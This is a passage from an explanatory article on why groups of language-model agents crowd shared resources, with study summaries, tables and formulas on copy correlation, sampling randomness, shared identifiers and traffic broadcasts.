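Johnson programmed both the learning and the tribes. An agent learns when a rule shifts its disposition by a small random amount, and it changes tribe when its loyalty score falls below a threshold. The experiment therefore shows what these rules do when small language models make the forecasts. It is not evidence that language models form tribes by themselves. Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 from formulas and simulated levels 3 to 5 in 20 runs of 500 rounds each.

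When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the plain coins at level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 overloaded it most. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 beat the coins and brought overloads close to zero. The same crossover appeared with 11 and 15 agents. Tribes lowered the overload rate when places were scarce (by 12 percentage points with 15 agents and 6 places) but raised it when they were plentiful (by 9 points with 10 places). Johnson's explanation is that the agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own, and that overloads become rare once a tribe fits within the capacity.

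A simpler cause could produce the same crossover. Johnson notes that the number of requests from the agents with tribes stayed around 3 or 4 even when there was more capacity. Seven agents that ignored the capacity and flipped fair coins would behave in the same way:

| Capacity | Overload with p = C/7 | Overload with p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
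| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, where C/N passes one half. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's agents with tribes overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. The sophisticated agents' advantage when places were plentiful may then come from leaving two or three places empty, which the overload rate doesn't count.

The scoring also affects Johnson's finding that some agents profit while the group fails. At a capacity of 1, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But the resource had room in only 8.5% of rounds, so nearly all of these wins came from holding back during an overload, and the agents almost never got the resource.

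### Reading the past and over-correcting

How agents see past rounds can matter as much as which model they use. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. On average, the agents split almost evenly. But when each agent received the full transcript of the game, including its own earlier answers, the emptier road had only about 15% of the drivers in a typical round, because the agents crowded onto one road and then the other.

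When the agents received a short summary of past rounds instead of full transcripts, the emptier road had about 40% of them. Fair coin flips would give 41% and a perfect split 50%, so the summary brought the agents from heavy herding to roughly chance. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that full transcripts make the agents short-sighted. The agents also switched roads less often when they saw only their own past choices, without the numbers on each road. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that full information can make congestion worse.

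Groups of models also over-correct in a game that rewards cooperation. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with four models from 2024 and 2025. In each round, every player in a group of 2 to 17 picks a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either that the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

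When the players knew the size of the error, groups of people corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139%, which means they overshot. These percentages play the same role as k in the example with two servers. People also changed their numbers less as they came closer to the target. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate, but none of the models' players did this.

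The models sometimes did better than people. In groups of two or three that learned only whether the total was too high or too low, people needed 9.3 rounds on average, while all four models needed between 6.7 and 8.1 when prompted to reason step by step. But in groups of 10 to 17, none of the models beat the people who knew the size of the error. Maini and colleagues also found that people improved from game to game, while the models mostly did not.

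### Agents that hold back

Some agents use less than their selfish share. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in two games about shared resources. In one, each agent bids for part of a fixed capacity, receives a share proportional to its bid and pays its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

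Agents prompted to maximize their payoff in the current round converged on the equilibrium. Agents prompted to maximize their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on where they started. In a third version, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint outcome. Their written reasoning often appealed to fairness. In the second game, where agents choose how much to produce, two agents cut production from 5 units each to 3.75 within five rounds, which raised each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28.

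Much of the cooperation came from the third prompt, which explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and suggested that agents signal with a low bid, match cooperation and punish defection. The agents also needed to see one another's individual choices. When Yao and colleagues showed groups of agents only the total, cooperation failed and the agents behaved erratically, although the total determines the payoffs. Agents that share an online service usually have even less information.

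These games are also easier than the bar in one respect, because all the agents can reach the best outcome by asking for less. When 100 agents each make an identical request for one of a service's 60 places, some need to act differently from others, and a shared sense of fairness doesn't determine which ones. Restraint could lower average demand if it is too high, but demand would still swing around that average.

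Even agents that can talk to each other don't necessarily keep a bar from getting crowded. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle that became crowded at 12 guests. The agents could message others nearby, and their prompt gave them no goal. In all ten runs, the number of guests settled slightly above 12. Agents often left the bar when it became crowded, and in one run a single agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

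This steady, mild overcrowding differs from the swings on Goodyear and colleagues' two roads, but talking may not be the reason. Takata and colleagues' agents had to walk to the bar, so they arrived at different times, and those inside learned immediately when it became crowded. Youssefmir and Huberman's simulated agents settled under similar conditions without exchanging messages.

### Tests with current models

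Current models can do far better than chance with a single partner. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without messages, telling each agent that the others ran on the same model. A score of 0 matches the game's least efficient symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst. In games that reward two players for choosing differently, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several smaller open models scored below −0.5.

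Agents that can differ only by chance can't score that well in the simplest version of such a game, so the copies must have differed in some other way. The most likely difference is that one played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which allows both to follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". Agents that call the same online service have no such numbers unless someone assigns them.

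Sinishaw and colleagues also tested teams of four to six agents, though only with the 11 open models because of the cost. In a congestion game with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51, but eight of the models scored below 0. With three actions, nearly all the models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

A larger model can also be better at dividing things up. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a one-round task in which two players lose if they claim the same items. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss made fewer conflicting claims and earned more than the 20-billion-parameter version. Giving the models more time to reason did not help. This is evidence against a general rule that bigger models coordinate worse, but the task again involves only two players.

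Larger groups of current models still crowd together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents chose between two servers, and all five of the tested models left capacity unused after learning that one server had recovered.

The cleanest comparison with coin flips comes from *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), in which 11 agents played the minority game. In each round, every agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results, wrote up to three sentences of reasoning and chose a side. Winners scored +1 and losers −1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the results come from the last 50.

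| Eleven agents | Volatility | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect 6–5 split | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each agent with a private random number | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| Fair coin flips | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.59 | −0.40 |

The smaller model matched coin flips and the stronger one did much worse. This is better evidence than Mori and Johnson's comparison that a stronger model can be worse at sharing, because both models come from the same family and received the same prompt. But the pilot was small, with one pair of models, three games for Flash-Lite and two for Pro. When Chong and colleagues mixed the two models in one population, the outcome depended on how many agents used the stronger one.

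The only agents in the table that beat the coin flips were Flash-Lite agents given a private random number. They did not simply use the number as a coin, since that would have left volatility at about 1. Chong and colleagues don't know what the agents did instead.

The simple strategy tables of the original minority game are a harder baseline than coin flips, because 11 agents that follow them with a memory of three rounds do better than chance. The language models had the same public record but did not use it to spread out.

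Correlation between the Pro agents' choices explains nearly all of their poor performance. Their average pairwise correlation was 0.16, which by the variance formula gives 11 agents a volatility of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6. Two agents with that correlation would choose the same side in about 58% of rounds, compared with 50% for two coin flips.

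## Why do copies of one model make the same choice?

Copies of one model make the same choice when the model gives one option nearly all the probability, or when they all work out their answer from the same detail in their prompts.

Suppose 100 copies of a model read the same prompt. Each copy samples its answer independently from the same probabilities. If the model requests a resource with probability 0.6 on this prompt, the copies do exactly as well as 100 people who each flip a coin weighted the same way. If the probability is 0.98, about 98 copies request it.

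The prompt usually changes from round to round, for example because it includes recent history. Let π be the probability that a copy makes a request in a given round, and p the average of π over all rounds. Two copies both make a request with probability π² in that round. Their covariance over many rounds is the average of π² minus p², which is the variance of π. Their pairwise correlation is therefore

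ρ = Var(π) / (p(1 − p)).

If π never changes, ρ is 0. If π is 1 in some rounds and 0 in the others, ρ is 1. Smaller changes in π also produce correlation. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in the minority game had a correlation of 0.16, which is what copies would have if their chance of picking side 1 swung between 0.3 and 0.7.

Whether copies choose differently therefore depends on how much chance there is in the model's answers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which two players win only if they choose differently, and notes that identical agents provably can't get the best payoff without randomness or messages. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a public random number doesn't by itself help identical programs, such as copies of one AI model started from the same prompt.

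### How alike the copies are

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measures how often two copies of a model give the same answer. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or algorithm. The paper distinguishes primary monoculture, which is how similar agents are when they have no reason to match or differ, from strategic monoculture, which is how they adjust that similarity when they do have a reason.

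Sixteen models and 301 people answered 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a color or a month. Each model answered each question 50 times in separate runs under each of three sets of instructions. One set allowed any valid answer, one offered a reward for matching another participant's answer, and one offered a reward for giving a different answer. The agreement rate is the chance that two answers to the same question match.

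| Agreement rate | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models were much better than people at matching each other's choices and much worse at making different ones. Agreement between copies did fall from 58% to 27% when differing earned a reward, but part of this drop may come from the wording, because the prompts that mentioned a reward also asked the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that request to the plain questions, agreement dropped from 57% to 45% for the 14 models still available.

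Models varied widely around the averages. When copies were rewarded for giving different answers, those of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time and averaged fewer than two different answers per question over 50 attempts. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, which is still almost three times as often as people did.

The models' written reasoning shows that they mostly understood the task. When they were rewarded for differing, they wrote mainly about choosing something obscure, but copies that look for an obscure answer tend to find the same one. On the month question, the models chose September 30% of the time when rewarded for differing, though it wasn't among their five most common answers when any month would do. The contrarian agents in Mori and Johnson's bar failed similarly, because they all opposed the same expected majority.

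Telling an agent that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points when the agents were rewarded for differing. The agents wrote more about randomizing, but whatever one copy concludes about the other, the other can conclude too. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports the same difficulty in agents that try to predict one another. When several targets were equally obvious, an agent predicting an identical agent only reproduced its own indecision. When agents harvested from a shared pool, each predicted that the others would harvest and so had a reason to harvest first, and the pool collapsed.

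Ballestero and colleagues also gave copies personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. The copies then behaved more like people, but still agreed significantly more often than people did when different choices were rewarded. Pairing different models helped much more, cutting agreement from 27% to 8%. Adding personas to these mixed pairs did not help further.

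### What temperature can and can't do

One way to make copies of a model choose differently is to raise its temperature, which makes its answers more random. Ballestero and colleagues tested 10 models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. Copies agreed less often at the highest temperature, which helped when the task rewarded different choices and hurt when it rewarded matching ones. When different choices were rewarded, copies still agreed more often than people did. Ballestero and colleagues excluded three other models because extreme temperatures made their output unintelligible.

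A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and randomly draws one token according to those probabilities. If the scores of two tokens differ by g and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring token is e^(g/T) times as likely as the other. A 70–30 split between two tokens requires g/T of about 0.85.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured these gaps in GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found some larger than 14. With a gap of 14 and a temperature of 1, the less likely answer comes up about once in 1.2 million calls. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, it comes up about once in 1,100. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 16.5.

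When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. But it correctly stated the 70–30 split when they asked it to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it.

Some of this concentration comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured how far the answers of OLMo 2, an open model, were from the requested distribution at each stage of this training, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The distance was 0.24 before the training and rose with each stage, to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a later version of the model. When asked for a random digit, the fully trained model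 put 69% of its probability on 3, while the version without this training put no more than 14% on any digit.

Gu and colleagues also raised the temperature of open models as high as 10. The answers still didn't match the requested distributions, and more of them were malformed. In another test, they asked Gemini models to pick one of four servers with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they picked only about once in 1,024 calls.

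Current models have the same problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability from 1% to 99%. When the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the other in only 6 of 960 answers. If a provider told 100 copies of one of these models to each make a request with probability 2/3, it would therefore get close to 100 requests instead of about 67. None of the temperatures Foster tried on three open models made their choices match the stated odds. Higher temperatures pushed their choices in a game towards 50–50, which would work for splitting agents between two equal servers but not for a service with room for one agent in five.

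Reasoning made the choices even more predictable. In Foster's test, Qwen3.8 27B missed the stated probability by 9 percentage points on average when it answered immediately and by 18 when it reasoned first. A likely cause is that the model settles on an answer while reasoning, so randomness in the last step can no longer change it. Foster also had the models play a game in which the equilibrium requires randomizing. In a sample of their reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the right probabilities every time and then argued for a single action. One answer included the words "But since I have to pick one" before naming its choice.

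Showing models their own past choices can correct how often they choose each option without making the choices random. With a stated probability of one half, five of Foster's six models chose each letter about half the time after seeing their past choices, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If copies that behave like this all start on the same server, they will move back and forth together, even though each uses both servers equally.

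Better prompting can make copies of a model choose the same answer less often. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were rewarded for giving different answers. The models therefore had enough different answers available but didn't use them in the original game.

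### Did player numbers help?

Sinishaw and colleagues report high scores for copies of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two-player games that reward choosing differently. These scores seem to contradict the idea that copies struggle to differ.

In the plainest version of such a game, two players choose among k options and win if they differ. If both draw from the same probabilities q₁ to qₖ, they differ with probability

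1 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₖ²).

This is largest when copies choose each of the k options with equal probability. That strategy is also the symmetric equilibrium, and it scores 0 on Sinishaw and colleagues' scale. Copies that can't tell themselves apart therefore can't average more than 0, however well they reason. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

Sinishaw and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the copies had player numbers. They describe the two copies as acting as Player 1 and Player 2, but later attribute the low scores partly to the lack of a player number that could break the tie. The high scores make sense only if the copies could tell which player they were, whether from a number, their position in the payoff table or the payoffs themselves. These scores are therefore evidence that strong models can use a difference between players, but not that they can score well without one.

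The open models that scored below −0.5 probably had the same information and failed to use it. In a two-option game, such a score means the copies chose differently less than 25% of the time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins.

The test was also easier than a real choice in one respect, because each agent only had to state a probability for every option. Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the score from these probabilities, so a copy that answered "50% each" scored 0 even if it would always have picked the first option when it had to choose. The low scores therefore come from poor plans, not from difficulty in carrying them out.

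The two or three agents on each team were interchangeable, so the low scores in the team games fit the idea that player numbers helped in the two-player games. But the team games were also harder because each agent had to anticipate how several agents would divide themselves among the options, instead of just one partner's choice. The hosted models didn't play the team games and might have done better.

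### Deciding by a shared detail

Even if each agent makes requests at the right average rate, the agents in a group can still all make the same choice. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put four copies of a model in a group and asked each whether to participate. The copies couldn't communicate, and the prompt didn't tell them the size of the group or ask them to choose randomly. The group's aim was to bring the share that participated, f, as close as possible to 1/3, and its loss was (f − 1/3)².

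Most prompts also included an identifier, a long code like those software uses to tell records or programs apart. Ezaki and colleagues varied which agents received which identifier and ran 64 groups for each arrangement.

| What the four agents saw | GPT-6 Sol: share participating | GPT-6 Sol: loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash: share participating | Gemini 3.8 Flash: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 0.067 | 0% | 0.111 |
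| A private random number each | 33% | 0.051 | 33% | 0.051 |
| A private random identifier each | 36% | 0.041 | 30% | 0.047 |
| One identifier, the same for all four | 36% | 0.211 | 32% | 0.192 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 95% | 0.385 | 93% | 0.368 |

The variance formula for attendance gives the yardsticks for these losses. Dividing it by N² turns the number of agents into a share, and adding the squared error of the average gives the expected loss:

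loss = p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N + (p − 1/3)².

With four agents, p = 1/3 and ρ = 0, the loss is (2/9)/4 = 0.056. With ρ = 1, the bracketed term is 4 and the loss is 2/9 = 0.22. If no agent participates, the loss is 1/9 = 0.111. If exactly one agent participates, the loss is 0.007, but the agents would need some way to choose which one.

Agents with private identifiers did about as well as agents flipping independent coins would. Their slightly lower losses are probably luck, since independently drawn identifiers can't systematically make the agents' choices differ more than independent coins would. When all four agents saw the same identifier, close to 1/3 of agents still participated on average, but the loss was almost as high as with full correlation. All four made the same choice in 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected from independent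 choices. The formula gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.9 for Sol and 0.85 for Gemini.

Ezaki and colleagues traced this to a rule based on the agent's identifier, a number written in 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then a to f). Sol and Gemini mostly participated if the number lay in the lowest third of its range. Under this rule, an agent whose identifier begins with 38 participates because the number is about 22% of the way up the range, while an agent whose identifier begins with b4, about 70% of the way up, stays out. GPT-5.4 mini tended to participate if the number was divisible by 3.

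A single agent can act with probability 1/3 by applying a rule to a private random identifier, which works as private randomness. When several agents apply the same rule to the same identifier, they all get the same answer. GPT-6 Luna followed the rules less consistently, and its loss with a shared identifier was only 0.092. The models used the rules only when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the choices of Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 followed neither rule.

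Correlation would do far more damage in a larger group. With 100 agents, the loss would be about 0.002 if they were independent, but with a correlation of 0.9 it would stay at 0.2, about 90 times as high.

Identifiers created at the same moment caused a different failure. One common type begins with the time of creation, so identifiers from the same millisecond differ only in their later digits. Read as numbers, all the identifiers in the experiment fell in the lowest 1% of the range, so the rule selected nearly every agent to participate. Almost the entire loss came from the wrong average, and the correlation was close to zero. An operator would need to measure both the average and the correlation to detect both this failure and the shared-identifier failure.

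Identical prompts alone need not do much harm. Without an identifier, Sol's copies all chose alike in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected from independent choices at their rate of participation. Gemini's copies never participated without an identifier. Summaries of its reasoning from an earlier trial often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would choose identically, so it was better for nobody to participate (a loss of 0.111) than for everybody to (a loss of 0.444). Because all the copies reasoned this way, they all stayed out, and the group's loss was twice that of independent coin flips.

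### Asking for independent choices

Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence telling each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. Without that sentence, sharing an identifier raised the loss by 0.17 for both Sol and Gemini, compared with private identifiers. With it, the increase was 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini. All four agents still made the same choice in 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if they had chosen independently. The instruction therefore weakened the correlation but didn't remove it.

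Without an identifier, the sentence didn't help Gemini, which still never participated, and it made Sol worse, reducing its participation from 24% of answers to 3%. Foster's results would predict this, because a model told to do something with probability 1/3 usually picks the more likely option, which here was to stay out.

The identifier's label also mattered. In the runs described so far, the identifier was called an agent identifier, which suggests that it belongs to the agent reading it. When Ezaki and colleagues called a shared identifier a record identifier instead, Sol's loss fell from about 0.21 to 0.149, still far above the 0.055 with private identifiers. Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each agent saw both its own identifier and a shared record identifier, it relied on its own, and the loss stayed near its level with private identifiers alone.

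Agents' choices can also depend on irrelevant details other than identifiers. With Japanese prompts and no identifier, Sol's choices depended partly on an irrelevant subject line. Sol was more likely to participate if the number of characters in the line, or the code number of its first distinctive character, was divisible by 3. Ezaki and colleagues found this pattern after the fact and confirmed it with new Japanese subject lines, where it changed the participation rate by 43 percentage points. The pattern disappeared in English, German and Korean. Because such dependences are hard to anticipate, removing identifiers from a prompt doesn't guarantee that copies will choose independently.

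Using models from different companies might not make the agents choose differently either. When Sol and the Gemini models saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected from independent choices. Ballestero and colleagues' mixed pairs did much better than copies because different models tend to name different cities or months. That advantage could vanish if the models apply the same rule to the same number, though Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed models.

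## What happens when every agent reads the same report or warning?

Agents that all read the same report tend to crowd onto whichever option it shows to be better. If they all expect the others to do this, they crowd onto the other option. Operators publish traffic reports and status pages so that everyone will use them, whereas a shared identifier aligns agents by accident.

### Fifty drivers and four broadcasts

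Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute for 60 days on two identical roads. A road with n of the N drivers on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so a trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. Each agent's prompt explained this, listed its own roads and travel times from the last five days, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The prompt also contained the day's traffic broadcast, which had four versions:

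- no report
- yesterday's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the less crowded road
- the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so that the road might become congested

Each version had ten runs.

| Broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | Agents on the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 99% |
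| Yesterday's times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |
| *Fair coin flips* | *60.8* | *50%* | *50%* |

Without a broadcast, the agents over-corrected. In one run, 29 of them were on one road and 21 on the other, so moving four agents would have balanced them. Instead, all 29 left the slower road and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. From then on, nearly the whole population changed roads every day.

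Publishing yesterday's times for both roads cut the agents' average trip from 96 minutes to 71, even though they could have worked out those times themselves. The two times always add up to 120 minutes, so an agent whose trip took 66 minutes could calculate that the other road took 54. The same broadcast raised the average trip from 61 minutes to 91 for simulated drivers that used no language model and simply favored the road with the lower estimated time. Their trips got longer because they all reacted to the same figures.

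### Why the crowd stayed put

With the warning, about 96% of the agents settled on one road and stayed there. Each morning they received a tip naming the nearly empty road and a warning that others would rush to it, so almost none of them went. The prediction was wrong because the agents believed it, as with the newspaper forecast of attendance at Arthur's bar. In a sample of the agents' stated reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

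This crowd was not in equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be one of four on the other road, where the trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Any one agent on the crowded road could therefore save about 69 minutes a day by switching while the others stayed.

The agents didn't learn from experience to use the empty road. In a version with 20 agents, an agent switched roads after a slow day only 3% of the time. The few that reached the empty road had a quick trip, then went straight back to the crowded one. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to 100 days, none of the ten populations of 50 agents escaped the crowding.

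The current message mattered more than the history. When yesterday's times replaced the warning on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier the day before. The jam moved to that road, and the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes. By days 36 to 50, the average had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the warning replaced the times, no agent took the emptier road on the first day.

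Adding yesterday's times to the warning reduced the average trip from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them when agents had only the tip raised it from 64 to 80. Too many agents then followed the tip, 82% instead of 54%.

### Steady bias and swings

If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

The added time depends only on how far the drivers are from an even split. If each of N drivers picks by an independent coin flip, the average of (p − ½)² is 1/(4N), which adds 0.8 minutes for 50 drivers.

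Now let f be the share of drivers who take the road that was emptier the day before. That road is one of the two, so p is either f or 1 − f, and the formula works equally well with f. Averaged over many days, it becomes

average trip = 60 + 160(mean of f − ½)² + 160 × variance of f.

The middle term is the loss from a steady bias towards or away from the emptier road, and the last term is the loss from day-to-day swings in that response.

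Without a broadcast, f was about 0.96 every day, and with the warning it was about 0.04. Both are 0.46 from one half, so the steady bias added about 34 minutes in each case. One crowd changed roads every day and the other never did, but f barely varied from day to day for both, so its variance added almost nothing. In the two-server example, this corresponds to k close to 2 without a broadcast and close to 0 with the warning.

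With yesterday's times, the bias added about 6 minutes and the swings about 5. With the tip, the bias added 0.4 minutes and the swings 4. The swings with the tip were about five times as large as they would be if the agents flipped coins, which by the variance formula corresponds to a pairwise correlation of roughly 0.09. So even the tip, the best of the four broadcasts, left the agents' choices slightly correlated.

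### Which models froze

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and the warning with other models and settings. The table shows the average trip time in minutes over five runs each.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |
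| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92 | 89 |

The warning made agents avoid the recommended road more, unless they already avoided it almost completely. Claude and Gemini agents followed the tip about a quarter of the time without the warning and 13% of the time with it. This increased the delay from their consistent bias by 11 to 13 minutes, but their responses also varied less, which reduced the delay by 5 to 10 minutes.

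Reasoning greatly reduced the damage for GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did much worse with reasoning than without it. At Luna's default setting, the population got stuck on one road in all ten runs, even when the agents saw only the tip. With the tip, Luna mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in its stated reasons for 88% of decisions, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Luna may have inferred the content of the warning without seeing it.

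Prompting every agent to think about how others might react probably contributed. The wording of the warning mattered too. One paraphrase froze GPT-5.4 mini in all three runs, while another froze it in none and led to an average trip of 83 minutes.

### Warning only a minority

A warning that does harm when every agent sees it can help when only some do. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip and warning and gave the others the previous day's travel times.

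| Warned agents (of 20) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

Agents that see yesterday's times go to the emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents do so about 4% of the time. If 30% of the agents get the warning, the average share going to the emptier road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or almost exactly half. The two groups' opposite biases cancel out, like crowds and anticrowds in the minority game. The roads remained less balanced than this calculation predicts because the cancellation removes the steady bias but not the swings.

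An operator would find this hard to use. The best result with 50 agents was 63.5 minutes, hardly better than the 64 minutes when everyone saw the plain tip. The right number of agents to warn also depends on how strongly each model reacts, and an operator often doesn't know which models its users run.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in rooms of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. The average trip took 62.0 minutes for players who saw yesterday's times and 61.8 for those who saw the tip and warning. If everyone chose by coin flip, the average would be 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

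People differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and these habits held across both halves of a session. On average, people took the emptier road 51% of the time with either message. Of 100 agents that saw the warning, 98 took the emptier road less than 10% of the time. The differences between people may explain why their rooms stayed balanced, but the experiment didn't test this directly. Also, only the agents were asked to anticipate other drivers.

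Another 240 people then shared roads with agents, and everyone saw the tip and the warning. The table includes the groups with only people or only agents for comparison.

| Agents and people | Room average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average | People on the tipped road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 62 | 62 | – | 51% |
| 5 and 15 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 and 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
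| 15 and 5 | 71 | 44 | 80 | 91% |
| 20 and 0 | 96 | – | 96 | – |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, which kept the room close to balance with up to 10 agents. With 15 agents, there were too few people to balance the roads. If all 15 agents took one road and all five people took the other, the agents' trip would take 80 minutes and the people's 40, for a room average of 70. The actual average was 71, so the people had corrected nearly all of the imbalance they could.

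People did this without knowing how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63% to 69% of the room, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. A habit of leaving a road after a slow trip and staying after a fast one would be enough to produce this behavior.

The room average doesn't show how unevenly crowding affects people. If owners bear their agents' travel times, those in the last mixed group who delegated the choice would spend 80 minutes on the road, and those who chose for themselves would spend 44.

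### When information hurts drivers who choose well

The frozen crowd lost time because its members ignored a better road, but learning about more roads can also make trips longer. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies networks in which drivers know about different sets of roads and each driver takes the quickest route they know. The paradox occurs when a group of drivers learns about more roads and its trips become longer in equilibrium.

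The simplest case, with one group of drivers, is a paradox that Braess described in 1968. Suppose two routes lead to a city, one with a narrow road followed by a wide road and the other with a wide road followed by a narrow road. A wide road always takes 60 minutes, and a narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Half the drivers take each route, so each trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

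Then everyone learns of an instant shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets a driver use both narrow roads. The first driver to try it needs only 30 + 30 = 60 minutes, so the others follow. When all of them use both narrow roads, the trip takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back, because both original routes now also take 120 minutes.

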